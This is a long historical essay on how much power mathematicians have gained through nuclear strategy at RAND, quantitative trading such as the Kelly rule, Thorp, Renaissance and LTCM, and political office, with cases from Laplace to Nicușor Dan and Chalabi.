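John von Neumann's most drastic advice had no effect. Around 1950 he favored preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear force. In an obituary for *Life* magazine, Clay Blair quoted him as asking why the United States should bomb the Soviets tomorrow rather than today. Some American officials and officers held similar views. President Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address in September 1950, and Eisenhower's government ruled it out in a policy paper at the end of 1954.

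Von Neumann's support for preventive war depended on his judgment that war was nearly certain and that the United States would do much worse if it waited. People sometimes attribute his position to game theory, but he could not have derived either judgment from the minimax theorem. The war never came, so the first judgment was probably wrong. Truman and Eisenhower were far less able mathematicians, but they were right about this, and the decision was theirs.

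### RAND and the bomber bases

Mathematicians had their best chance to shape nuclear strategy at RAND. The air force set it up in California after the war to study future weapons, and paid nearly all its costs in the early years. Von Neumann consulted there, and its mathematicians did much of the early work in game theory.

Much of that work dealt with small tactical problems. In one problem, two aircraft fly toward each other, and each has a single shot. A pilot who fires early will probably miss, but one who waits may be shot down first. RAND's mathematicians worked out when to fire, and showed that the answer depends on whether each pilot can tell that the other has fired. This was good mathematics, but it assumed that the pilots knew exactly how their accuracy improved as they got closer.

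RAND's first big attempt at broader advice went badly. In 1950, a team led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson compared a huge number of possible bomber fleets and recommended a large force of cheap, fairly slow propeller-driven aircraft. The air force wanted fast jets, and officers also objected that the study counted the cost of aircraft but put no value on the lives of their crews. Paxson's team had found the best fleet for the wrong objective, an error similar to a defender's misjudging what a target is worth.

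The study that established RAND's reputation used little advanced mathematics. In 1951 the air force asked where it should build overseas bases for its bombers, and RAND gave the question to Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained as a mathematical logician. Wohlstetter asked what would happen if the Soviet Union attacked the bases first, rather than simply looking for the cheapest bases within reach of Soviet targets. He and his colleagues found that a surprise attack could destroy most of the bombers on the ground. Bases near the Soviet Union put American bombers closer to their targets but were also easier for Soviet bombers to reach.

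Wohlstetter's team compared several arrangements by estimating what each would cost and how many bombers would survive an attack. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only to refuel them. They then gave air force officers around ninety briefings, and the air force adopted their main recommendations in late 1953. As with Blackett's convoys, the most valuable step was finding a better question than the sponsor's, which was where bases near the Soviet Union would be cheapest. A system that only answered the questions it was given would not have considered keeping the bombers in the United States.

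The air force might have changed its plans anyway. Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, was already buying tanker aircraft to refuel them in flight, and its commander, Curtis LeMay, did not want to depend on foreign bases. The study probably made the change faster and more thorough, but it did not conflict with LeMay's interests the way Blackett's advice had conflicted with Harris's.

Wohlstetter's team thought hard about how the Soviets would respond, which is the basic idea of game theory, but they didn't reach their answer by solving a game. When critics in the 1960s blamed game theory for making strategists callous about nuclear war, Wohlstetter replied that it had played very little part in their work. Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent a year at RAND, did use small tables of payoffs to explain threats and bargaining. But his best-known ideas, such as the idea that a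 country can gain by giving up its freedom to back down, can be understood without calculation.

### Did the strategists change what governments did?

In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan portrays the RAND strategists as a small group who shaped how American officials thought about nuclear war. His best evidence comes from 1961, when Robert McNamara became secretary of defense and hired several of them. McNamara had inherited a war plan that called for an enormous attack on nearly everything at once. The RAND analyst William Kaufmann briefed him on a plan to attack Soviet military forces first and spare the cities, to give the Soviets a reason to spare American ones. McNamara was impressed, had the military add more options to the war plan, and announced the new approach in a 1962 speech.

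Within a couple of years he had largely dropped the idea in public, because the air force was using it to ask for more missiles. An attack on Soviet forces needs many more weapons than an attack on cities. So even in Kaplan's account, which gives the strategists a lot of credit, the most powerful official they persuaded largely stopped defending their idea in public once it became expensive.

The historian Bruce Kuklick is much more skeptical. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), he argues that the strategists' ideas had little effect on the main decisions and mostly served to justify what politicians had chosen for other reasons. The American decision in the 1960s to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles fits his view. The political scientist Desmond Ball concluded that the number came out of bargaining between the air force, the White House and Congress, and no calculation had shown that the country needed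 that many.

Kuklick seems to be right about most of the largest decisions. Presidents rejected preventive war, and political bargaining settled the size of the missile force. But supplying justifications can also bring influence. In the mid-1960s, McNamara said that the United States needed enough weapons to destroy roughly a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after absorbing a first strike. His analysts had shown that, beyond a certain point, extra weapons would do little more damage. McNamara may well have adopted this standard mainly because he wanted to stop buying missiles. But generals who asked for more then had to argue against a numerical standard, and he could refuse them more easily. The analysts' work had increased McNamara's power, but he could still have dismissed any of them.

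The gradual influence of ideas is harder to measure. Officials now take it for granted that nuclear forces should be able to survive a surprise attack, and Wohlstetter did as much as anyone to spread that idea. But the United States might have built such forces even if RAND had never existed, because missile submarines are very hard to find and the navy had its own reasons to build them.

The historian Paul Erickson finds in *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015) that different groups used different parts of game theory for their own purposes, and that it never worked as a single theory of how governments should act. Its early military supporters hoped to find a general measure of "military worth" that would supply the values in tables like the one above, but they never did. Game theory was more successful as a source of new mathematics, as a way to set up experiments on cooperation,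 and later in biology, where evolution can take the place of rational choice.

Some of the best work the US government paid for was of little use to it. In the 1960s, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired a group of game theorists, including Robert Aumann and John Harsanyi, to study negotiations in which each side knows things the other does not. The group worked out how much a negotiator should reveal when the two sides will meet many times, since using a secret tends to give it away. Aumann and Harsanyi later won the Nobel Prize in economics. The group's reports became the basis of an important branch of game theory, but there is little evidence that the agency's negotiators ever used them.

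## How quantitative traders turned mathematics into money

Quantitative traders, who choose their trades with statistical models instead of judging companies one at a time, are the clearest case of mathematicians gaining something for themselves. Codebreakers and strategists needed a government to act on their work, but a trader who finds a pattern in prices needs only some money and a broker, and can keep most of the profit.

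### How a small edge becomes a fortune

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before betting closes. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything each time. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but the first wrong message leaves the gambler broke. The gambler should therefore bet only a fraction of the money each time, and Kelly worked out which fraction makes it grow fastest.

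Suppose a bet pays even odds and wins with probability *p*. A gambler who stakes a fraction *f* of their capital multiplies it by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Over many bets, the capital grows at an average rate of

$$g(f) = p\log(1+f) + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

per bet. This is highest when

$$\frac{p}{1+f} = \frac{1-p}{1-f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 2p-1$$

which is the Kelly rule for even odds.

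In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, a computer scientist who helped run the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right 50.75 percent of the time. The figure is anecdotal, and real trades don't pay even odds, but it shows how small an edge can be. With *p* at 0.5075, the Kelly stake is 1.5 percent of capital. Over 10,000 independent bets, the gambler can expect 5,075 wins and 4,925 losses, a surplus of 150. The typical swing (one standard deviation) is 100, so the gambler still has about a 1 in 15 chance of losing more bets than they win. After only 100 bets, the expected surplus is 1.5 and the typical swing is 10, so the edge is hard to detect. After a million bets, the expected surplus is 15,000 and the typical swing is 1,000, so losing overall is practically impossible.

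The table shows how the size of the stake affects the result of 10,000 such bets.

| Stake | Median final capital, starting from $1 | Chance of ending below $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% (half the Kelly stake) | $2.33 | 13% |
| 1.5% (the Kelly stake) | $3.08 | 23% |
| 3% (twice the Kelly stake) | $1.00 | 50% |
| 4.5% (three times the Kelly stake) | $0.03 | 77% |

A gambler who stakes too much can lose nearly everything on bets that are in their favor. Gaining 1.5 percent and then losing 1.5 percent leaves slightly less than before, and this loss grows quickly with the stake. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) recommends staking less than the Kelly rule prescribes, because traders usually overestimate their edge. Staking half the Kelly amount gives up only a quarter of the growth rate and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting capital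 from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8.

Trading costs can easily wipe out such a small edge. A $100 bet at these odds gains $1.50 on average. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices cost $1, 50 cents is left, a third of the original edge. The gambler would then need nine times as many bets to overcome luck, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the edge.

It is also hard to know whether an edge is real. Someone who tests 1,000 worthless trading rules on 10,000 past trades each should expect about 67 of them to do as well as a rule with a true success rate of 50.75 percent. Bad data makes this worse. If a database leaves out companies that went bankrupt, buying stocks after a steep fall will look very profitable, because every company in it survived.

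Kelly also proved that when the odds are fair, the fastest rate at which the gambler's money can grow equals the rate at which the wire delivers information. So the Kelly rule only determines how much to bet, and the profit comes from knowing something that the odds don't reflect, just as Britain's advantage at sea came from reading German messages.

### Thorp's path from blackjack to hedge funds

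Edward Thorp, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the first people to use Kelly's rule. In blackjack, each card dealt changes the odds on the rest, and a deck with many tens and aces left favors the player. Thorp used an IBM computer to work out a way to track these changes, so that a player could bet little most of the time and more when the deck was good. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told him about Kelly's paper in 1960, and Thorp used it to decide how much to bet.

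Thorp presented his results at a mathematics conference in 1961, and several groups offered to finance him. He won steadily in Nevada until the casinos barred him. Because they could decide who played, they could stop him without finding a mistake in his mathematics. He then wrote *Beat the Dealer*, which sold over 500,000 copies.

He next studied warrants, which give their owner the right to buy a company's stock at a fixed price. By 1967 he had a formula for what a warrant should cost. If one was overpriced, he could bet against it and buy the stock. Gains on one would roughly offset losses on the other, leaving him the overcharge as profit. In 1969 he and a stockbroker, Jay Regan, founded a hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors), later named Princeton/Newport Partners. The fund's money included $25,000 of blackjack winnings and $100,000 in book royalties, according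 to the Los Angeles Times' *Math Whiz’s Newport Office Untouched by Indictments* (1988).

Thorp kept the formula secret to protect his investors. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published essentially the same one in 1973, and Scholes later shared a Nobel Prize for this work. In an interview, *Putting the Cards on the Table* (2011), Thorp recalls going to dinner with Black soon afterward, ready to show him the solution to a harder problem about options. When Black said nobody had solved it, Thorp put the papers back in his briefcase. He lost his advantage when other researchers published a solution around 1977.

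Princeton/Newport earned 19.6 percent a year and never had a losing quarter in its first 19 years. Thorp estimates that he made about 1.25 million bets for investors over 28 years, averaging $65,000 each, with returns of around 20 percent a year. At that rate, $1 grows to about $180 over the 28 years. Luck is unlikely to explain a record built on so many bets.

In August 1988, a grand jury indicted Regan and four other partners over allegedly fake trades that saved taxes. Prosecutors did not charge Thorp, whose team of 40 did the calculations on the other side of the country, but the case ended the fund, which had survived every market since 1969. It closed at the end of the year, and courts later threw out most of the convictions.

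Trading patterns also earn less as more people use them. Around the end of 1979, one of Thorp's researchers found that buying the stocks that had fallen most in the past month, and betting against those that had risen most, would have earned about 20 percent a year. Thorp set the idea aside, and a trader at the bank Morgan Stanley discovered it independently in 1982. Thorp ran a fund based on such patterns from 1992 to 2002, but its returns fell from the 20 percent range to the low teens as competitors arrived.

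### Renaissance and the Medallion fund

James Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, the most successful quantitative firm. He broke codes at a research institute that worked for the US National Security Agency until the institute fired him in 1968 for publicly opposing the Vietnam War. He then led the mathematics department at Stony Brook University in New York and won a major prize in geometry. In 1978 he left to trade currencies, and the company he started became Renaissance.

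According to Zuckerman, Simons hired other mathematicians, often former codebreakers, and the early years went badly. Leonard Baum, who had helped invent a method for inferring hidden causes from a series of observations, came to prefer his own hunches and lost a lot of money. James Ax, a prize-winning algebraist, ran the Medallion fund when it opened in 1988. By the following spring it had fallen nearly 30 percent from its peak, and Simons ordered him to stop trading. Elwyn Berlekamp, an expert on error-correcting codes, then rebuilt the system to hold positions for days instead of weeks. This let the fund make many more bets, and in 1990 it gained 55 percent after fees.

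In 1993 Simons hired Mercer and Peter Brown, who had worked on speech recognition at IBM. Their stock-trading system made little money until a young programmer, David Magerman, found that one line of code relied on a typed-in value for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that was years out of date.

Institutional Investor reported that Renaissance had about 300 employees by late 2025, including 90 with doctorates in mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields. Renaissance's Medallion fund returned 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2021, and 39 percent after. The firm charged 4 percent of the money in the fund each year plus 36 to 44 percent of the profits. The fund has been closed to outsiders since 2005, so the fees mostly move money between people at Renaissance.

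Such a fund can't grow indefinitely, because its own buying raises the prices it pays. Suppose a stock is 0.1 percent too cheap, and each $1 million Renaissance spends on it raises the average price it pays by 0.01 percent. A $1 million purchase then earns $900, and a $5 million purchase earns $2,500. A $10 million purchase earns nothing, because the average price has risen by the full 0.1 percent. Renaissance has therefore kept Medallion at roughly $10 billion in recent years and paid out the profits.

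Because of the cap, nobody could leave their profits in the fund to compound at its famous 66 percent a year, a rate that would have turned $1,000 invested in 1988 into about $30 billion by the end of 2021. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, used the fund's size and trading profits to estimate a compounded return of 32.6 percent before fees. They also estimated that Simons's wealth grew 25.6 percent a year over 33 years. These estimates are consistent with Medallion's yearly returns, but they are a better guide to the power its owners gained because they measure how fast a fortune could grow when most of each year's profit had to go somewhere less lucrative. Kelly had noted that his rule requires a gambler to be able to reinvest winnings.

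A $10 billion fund that gains 66 percent in a year makes $6.6 billion. That is a very large amount for 300 people, but only about a thousandth of what the US government spends in a year. Anyone trying to finance large projects by trading with a theorem-proving AI would face the same limit.

Renaissance's mathematicians do far worse when they cannot trade quickly in small amounts. The firm also runs funds for outside investors, which hold stocks for longer so that they can handle more money. In 2020, Medallion reportedly gained 76 percent while the largest outside fund, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, lost about a fifth of its value. The finance professor Bradford Cornell found the outside funds' returns "relatively mundane", according to Institutional Investor.

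Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* (2025) reports that the equities fund gained 22.7 percent in 2024. That was its best year since 2011, but the S&P 500 returned about 25 percent. In the first 11 months of 2025 the fund returned only 2.34 percent, even after gaining 12.65 percent in November, according to Taub's *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (2025). Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that by the end of October 2026 the fund was up 12.3 percent for the year and a second fund for outside investors was up 22.4 percent.

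Other firms sometimes do as well or better. David Shaw, a computer scientist, left Morgan Stanley in 1988 and sought $10 million to start a quantitative fund. Thorp recalls spending a day discussing the plan with him. *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers of 2025* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Shaw's firm gained up to 28 percent in 2025, while the main fund at Bridgewater, which bets on interest rates, currencies and whole economies, gained 34 percent. But nobody seems to have matched Medallion for long. Fortune's obituary of Simons (2024) notes that competitors tried to copy the fund for more than three decades. Simons protected his profits by refusing to explain how it worked.

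### How Long-Term Capital Management failed

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had at least as much academic prestige as Renaissance. John Meriwether, a former bond trader at Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994, and his partners included Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on pricing options. The fund returned about 40 percent after fees in both 1995 and 1996.

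Many of its trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together. For instance, investors often pay slightly more for the newest 30-year US government bond than for one issued six months earlier, because the newest is easier to sell. A trader can buy the old bond, bet against the new one, and wait for the gap to close. The profit may be only 20 cents on $100 of bonds, so the trader borrows to increase the return. With $4 of their own money behind each $100, the trader earns 5 percent if the gap narrows by 20 cents, but loses 5 percent if it widens by 20 cents first.

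By the end of 1997 LTCM had more money than it could easily use, so it gave $2.7 billion back to investors. It kept its positions about as large as before, so it had more debt for each dollar of its own money. In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Frightened investors worldwide rushed into the assets that were safest and easiest to sell, and the price gaps that LTCM had expected to close widened almost everywhere at once.

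The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, about 44 percent of its capital but less than 1.5 percent of the $125 billion in assets it held. That left $2.3 billion in capital, so a further 2 percent fall in its assets would have wiped it out. Its positions were too large to sell easily.

LTCM had more than 60,000 trades on its books, but it failed because they were not independent. Suppose the correlation between any two of the gambler's 10,000 bets is just 0.01. The expected surplus is still 150, but the typical swing rises from 100 to about 1,000. The gambler is then no safer than someone making 99 independent bets. LTCM's managers had estimated the correlations between its trades mostly from calmer periods, when they were low.

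*Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, by Fleming and Liu, reports that 14 banks and brokerage firms agreed on 23 September to put $3.6 billion into the fund. The Federal Reserve brought them together because it feared a collapse would hurt other markets, but it lent no money. The firms took 90 percent of the fund and control of its trading. The partners' decisions had mattered to the whole financial system for a few weeks, but their creditors set the terms of the rescue.

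The banks closed out the trades over the next year or so and got their money back with a small profit. Many of the fund's bets may therefore have been right in the long run, but it had borrowed too much to wait. Medallion also borrowed heavily, at times many dollars for each dollar of its own, but it held positions briefly and could usually get out of them. The paper *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) finds that Medallion's yearly returns fit a fund taking only about 7 percent of the risk that the Kelly rule would allow. This estimate rests on a simple model of a secretive fund, but if it is roughly right, Renaissance was extremely cautious for the size of its edge.

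### How many skilled traders fail

People hear about Simons and Thorp because they succeeded, and about LTCM because its collapse nearly brought down other firms. Most funds close without attracting much notice. The economists Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha found that fewer than a quarter of the hedge funds that reported their returns to a large database in 1996 were still doing so in 2004. Counting only the survivors raised the average annual return by about 4.4 percentage points. Many funds that stop reporting have failed, though a very successful one may stop because it no longer wants new investors.

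Quantitative funds don't seem to do much better than others. Campbell Harvey and colleagues compared over 9,000 funds between 1996 and 2014 and found that, after adjusting for risk, those run by computer models performed about as well as those run by human judgment. Harvey's co-authors worked for a company that sells computer-run funds, so they had no obvious reason to understate how well such funds did. The study could not measure how good each fund's mathematicians were, but many of these firms hire people with the same kinds of doctorates as Renaissance does.

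In August 2007, many quantitative stock funds that had found similar patterns lost money within the same few days. Zuckerman reports that Medallion lost about a fifth of its value but recovered and had an excellent year. Other funds had to sell near the bottom. Even large, established firms can run into trouble. Hedgeweek reports that in the fall of 2026 the quantitative firm Engineers Gate was among those that cut staff and reduced their positions after poor results.

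Luck alone would produce some impressive records. If 10,000 funds with no skill each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about ten would beat it ten years in a row. Luck can't plausibly explain three decades of Medallion's returns, but it may have helped decide which group of talented mathematicians got that far. If Simons had closed the fund in the spring of 1989, hardly anyone would now cite him as evidence that mathematics makes people rich.

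Nobody knows what share of mathematicians who try trading become very wealthy. Surely many more end up in a well-paid job at a firm someone else owns. The talent surveys fit this, since median incomes in SMPY's top 0.01 percent were comfortable but far short of a trader's fortune.

### What Mercer and Simons bought

Mercer became co-head of Renaissance when Simons retired around 2010, and was one of the largest donors in the 2016 US election. He gave more than $20 million to Republican candidates and groups, including $13.5 million to a group supporting Senator Ted Cruz. After Cruz lost the party's presidential nomination to Donald Trump, Mercer and his daughter Rebekah backed Trump. In August 2016, at Rebekah Mercer's urging, Trump put two of the family's allies, Steve Bannon and Kellyanne Conway, in charge of his campaign.

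This may have been the most influential thing the Mercers did. Trump won the three states that decided the election by a total of about 78,000 votes. With a margin that small, a better-run campaign could have made the difference, but so could many other things. The money also bought longer-term influence through the news site Breitbart, in which Mercer had invested about $10 million. Bannon ran the site, and it helped build support for Trump's views on immigration before Trump was a candidate.

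Of Mercer's purchases, his investment in Cambridge Analytica most resembled his own work. The company said it could predict voters' personalities from data and send them advertisements to match. But some of Cruz's staff complained that its personality models did not work, and Trump's campaign relied mainly on the Republican Party's data. The British privacy regulator later found that the company's methods were mostly standard. Cambridge Analytica got much of its data from Facebook users without their consent, and it shut down in 2018 after the resulting scandal.

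Otherwise, mathematics seems to have played little part once Mercer had the money. Sheldon Adelson, who owned casinos, gave Republicans much more in the same election, and politicians listened to him at least as closely. Mercer's political influence also had limits. Renaissance fired Magerman after he publicly criticized Mercer's politics in 2017, but some investors were unhappy too, and that November Mercer announced that he would step down as co-head. In 2021, people at Renaissance agreed to pay as much as $7 billion to settle a dispute over taxes on Medallion's profits, even though a president Mercer had helped elect had been in office for four years of that dispute.

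Simons gave mainly to Democrats, including at least $7 million to the main group supporting Hillary Clinton in 2016. So two leaders of the same firm spent millions on opposite sides of that election, and some of their spending probably canceled out.

His charitable giving was much larger, and its results are easier to see. The foundation he started with his wife Marilyn has given billions of dollars to science and education. It pays for a research institute in New York where scientists develop computer methods for astronomy, biology and other fields. In 2006, when a shortage of federal money threatened to idle a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Simons and some colleagues gave $13 million to keep it running. The effect of that gift is unusually clear because the laboratory had already said it could not afford to run the collider that year.

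Simons could also use gifts to influence government policy. He wanted New York to let its public universities raise tuition, and made clear that a very large donation to Stony Brook depended on it. The state passed such a law in 2011, and he gave the university $150 million that December. Few geometry professors would have had the money to make that offer, though the law might have passed without him because the governor and the universities wanted it too.

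Mathematics probably helped Simons as a donor. He knew many leading scientists, could judge some of their work himself, and had spent decades hiring researchers and getting them to cooperate. A donor without that background could have paid for the same buildings but might have chosen worse researchers to work in them.

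## Mathematicians in politics

Simons and Mercer bought political influence with money from trading. A few other mathematicians have held office or persuaded officeholders to trust them. Their mathematics may have given them a method for making decisions, a credential that impressed others or useful acquaintances, or it may have had nothing to do with their rise.

### Laplace, Painlevé and Villani in France

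Pierre-Simon Laplace, who worked out much of the mathematics of planetary motion and probability, became France's interior minister on 12 November 1799, days after Napoleon Bonaparte seized power. He held the post for only six weeks. Napoleon later complained that Laplace looked for subtleties everywhere and brought the spirit of the "infinitely small" into administration, a joke about the tiny quantities used in calculus.

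Napoleon was not a neutral judge of Laplace, though his remark is often quoted as proof that mathematicians can't govern. He made it in exile, after Laplace had voted in the Senate in 1814 to depose him. The historian of mathematics Ivor Grattan-Guinness thought Napoleon had meant Laplace to be only a short-term figurehead. The job then went to Napoleon's brother Lucien, who had helped carry out the coup. Laplace's six weeks in office were also not unusually short for the time. Six of the thirteen spells in the office between August 1790 and April 1794 were shorter.

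Laplace's fame and his connection to Napoleon, whom he had examined as a young artillery cadet in 1785, may well have got him the post, but they didn't help him keep it. Being a scientist doesn't seem to have been the problem, because Lucien's successor, the chemist Jean-Antoine Chaptal, ran the ministry until 1804. Chaptal had also owned chemical factories, so he had experience managing people. Lazare Carnot, a mathematician who did much to organize the French armies in the 1790s, had likewise spent years as an army engineer.

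Paul Painlevé, an expert on differential equations, entered public life through the case of Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer whom the army had wrongly convicted of treason. At Dreyfus's second trial in 1899, Painlevé read out a letter from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who explained why the prosecution's argument from probability was worthless. The court still convicted Dreyfus again. Painlevé won a seat in parliament in 1910, and during the First World War he became minister for education and inventions. He brought in another mathematician, Émile Borel, to organize scientific work on weapons, and later made him navy minister. Mathematics therefore gave Painlevé a reputation, some technical judgment and able colleagues to appoint.

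As war minister in 1917, Painlevé doubted General Robert Nivelle's plan for a great offensive, but the government let it go ahead. After it failed, he replaced Nivelle with Philippe Pétain. He became prime minister that September and lost a vote in parliament nine weeks later. His second term, in 1925, lasted about seven months and ended when he couldn't get parliament to agree on how to deal with the government's debts. He could surely follow the calculations better than most deputies, but the dispute was about who should pay. French governments of the period rarely lasted long.

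Cédric Villani, who won a Fields Medal in 2010, was elected to the French parliament in 2017 with 69 percent of the second-round vote. He ran for Emmanuel Macron's new party, which recruited many political novices and won 308 of the 577 seats, so an unknown candidate might have won his district too. His medal made more difference after the election, when the government asked him to write a report on artificial intelligence that Macron drew on for a national strategy in 2018.

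Villani then sought his party's nomination for mayor of Paris. The party chose someone else and expelled him when he ran anyway. He got about 8 percent of the vote in the first round in 2020. Two years later he ran for parliament again, this time for an alliance of the left, and lost by 19 votes. We can infer almost nothing about his ability from such a small margin. His failure to win the mayoral nomination is better evidence, because he needed to persuade party officials and his Fields Medal doesn't seem to have helped much.

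### Lee Hsien Loong and Nicușor Dan

Lee Hsien Loong was the top mathematics student of his year at Cambridge in 1973. The mathematician Béla Bollobás, who taught him, thought he could have become a world-class researcher. Lee decided against it because he wanted to live in Singapore and thought a mathematician had little say in what happened there. He gave these reasons in a letter to his tutor, which Lee's father later printed in his own memoirs.

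Lee Hsien Loong is the son of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister. He rose to brigadier general in the army, entered parliament in 1984 at the age of 32, and was prime minister from 2004 to 2024. Singapore's government gives great weight to academic results when choosing officials, so his Cambridge mathematics degree was a valuable credential and made it easier to argue that he deserved his position. But of the more than 200 people who have come top since Cambridge began ranking its mathematics students in the eighteenth century, Lee seems to be the only one who has led a country, while sons of national founders have done so much more often.

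Lee is a clear case of someone who left mathematics because he wanted influence, so a count of professional mathematicians would miss him.

Nicușor Dan, the president of Romania, had no such family. He won gold medals with perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1987 and 1988, earned a doctorate in France and returned to Romania in 1998. In 2006 he founded an association to protect Bucharest's parks and old buildings, and it won 23 court cases against the local authorities. His mathematical training may have suited him to this work, which requires checking long arguments for errors, but lawyers do that too. He ran for mayor of Bucharest in 2012 and 2016, getting 8.5 percent and then 30.5 percent of the vote, and won in 2020 and 2024.

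In the presidential election of May 2025, Dan finished 20 points behind the nationalist George Simion in the first round, then beat him in the second with 53.6 percent of the vote. DW describes Dan's manner as uncharismatic but approachable. A comment in RUSI's *Romanian presidential election* (2025) attributes his victory to his being the only alternative to Simion and belonging to no party when voters had rejected the mainstream ones. His doctorate did impress some people in higher education, a fairly small group of voters. Times Higher Education's *University reform vital in tough times, Romania’s new leader told* quotes a higher education researcher who expected him to make university reform a priority because he seemed to understand academic work.

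Dan's record in office has so far disappointed most Romanians. The president nominates the prime minister, but parliament has to approve the choice. Całus (2026), in *Romania is no closer to a new government*, describes how the Social Democrats left the governing coalition and helped bring down the government in May 2026. Dan's first nominee for prime minister gave up for lack of votes. His second, Adrian Veștea, came from the National Liberals, whose leader refused to govern with the Social Democrats. Dan picked Veștea without consulting the party's leadership, probably hoping that enough Liberals would follow Veștea into a coalition. Most of them voted against Veștea, and the party was more divided than before.

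A third nominee also failed. On 20 October, parliament approved the fourth, the diplomat Luca Niculescu, with 280 votes when 233 were needed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Romanian parliament approves pro-EU gov't after months of deadlock*. Dan still gained something from the crisis. The cabinet includes several technocrats close to him, according to News.at's *Rumäniens Parlament bestätigt Minderheitsregierung* (2026). Andrei and Duca (2026) argue in *Trei victorii pentru Nicușor Dan și trei oameni* that he keeps control over the prime minister. He also avoided an early election, which he feared would strengthen Simion's party.

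But the crisis damaged public trust in him. OSW's *Prezydentura zawiedzionych nadziei* (2026) reports that the share of Romanians who trusted Dan fell from 47 percent just after his inauguration to 27.6 percent in March 2026 and 16–18 percent by mid-November. Teșcan's *Nicușor Dan* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked him that month about people who had voted for him as the lesser evil, he replied that he was the same person they had elected and had made the best decisions he could.

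Some of this would have happened to any president. Romania's budget deficit was already 9.3 percent of its economic output in 2024, and by mid-2026 inflation had been around 10 percent for a year. Dan has also pointed out that a government needs the support of half of parliament, and that no president can make up the difference for parties with 30 percent (ACTMedia, *President Nicusor Dan dismisses claims PNL-USR could have governed with his backing*, 2026). He is right, but his main difficulty was getting party leaders who disliked each other to make a deal, and he added to it by going around one of them.

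### Berezovsky and Chalabi

Boris Berezovsky spent many years studying the mathematics of decisions at a Moscow research institute. In 1984 he published a book with Alexander Gnedin on the problem of when to stop searching. Suppose an employer interviews many candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer is most likely to get the best candidate by rejecting the first 37 percent and then hiring the next one who is better than all of those. This succeeds about 37 percent of the time.

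Berezovsky appears to have made little or no use of this mathematics in becoming rich. The contacts he made through his research were more useful. His institute had worked for AvtoVAZ, the Soviet Union's largest carmaker, and in 1989 he founded a company with some of its managers to sell its cars. The company took cars on credit and paid for them much later, when inflation had wiped out most of the debt's value, an arrangement that any dealer with the same contacts could have made.

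Berezovsky then helped publish President Boris Yeltsin's memoirs, which got him into Yeltsin's circle. By the mid-1990s he had great influence over Russia's main television channel and a share of the profits of an oil company, Sibneft. In 1996 he and other businessmen financed Yeltsin's re-election campaign, and the channel promoted Yeltsin heavily. Yeltsin gave Berezovsky a senior post on Russia's Security Council.

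This power depended on the president's favor. Berezovsky supported Vladimir Putin's rise, quarreled with him within months of his election in 2000, and fled abroad. He also lost control of the television channel. In 2012 he lost a lawsuit in London against his former associate Roman Abramovich for more than $5 billion. He said they had made their deals orally, and the judge did not find him a reliable witness.

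Ahmed Chalabi came from a wealthy Baghdad family and earned a doctorate in algebra at the University of Chicago in 1969. He taught mathematics in Beirut, then founded a bank in Jordan that collapsed in 1989. A Jordanian court convicted him of fraud in his absence, and he said the conviction was political. In 1992 he helped found the Iraqi National Congress, a group of exiles who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA initially funded the group.

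Chalabi made a valuable connection at Chicago with Albert Wohlstetter, who taught there and had led RAND's study of bomber bases. Wohlstetter later introduced him to Richard Perle, a defense official who became one of the most prominent advocates of war with Iraq. When the CIA lost confidence in Chalabi in the mid-1990s, he turned to Congress, where his lobbying helped pass a 1998 law that made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. He was charming and persistent, and he knew what each listener wanted to hear. None of this required mathematical skill, though his doctorate from Chicago probably helped.

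After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Chalabi's group introduced American officials and journalists to defectors, some of whom told false stories about Iraqi weapons. Official inquiries reached different conclusions about the effect of these stories. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that sources linked to the group had a minimal effect on prewar intelligence assessments. In 2006, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that false information from such sources had supported key assessments and had circulated widely.

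Writers disagree even more about the decision to invade. The journalist Aram Roston called his 2008 biography of Chalabi *The Man Who Pushed America to War*. The historian Melvyn Leffler's *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) instead puts President George W. Bush at the center, emphasizing his fear of another attack and his confidence in American power. Joseph Stieb's *The Regime Change Consensus* (2021) traces how politicians of both parties came to believe during the 1990s that Saddam had to go. Chalabi helped spread that belief, but many people who had never met him shared it.

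Leffler and Stieb seem closer to the truth about the decision to invade. Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, had their own reasons for war and would probably have invaded without Chalabi. He may have made the war easier to sell to Congress and the newspapers. He may also have affected the planning, since some Pentagon officials hoped exiles like him could take over quickly. But even a 5 percent increase in the chance of a war that killed well over 100,000 people would be an enormous effect for one lobbyist.

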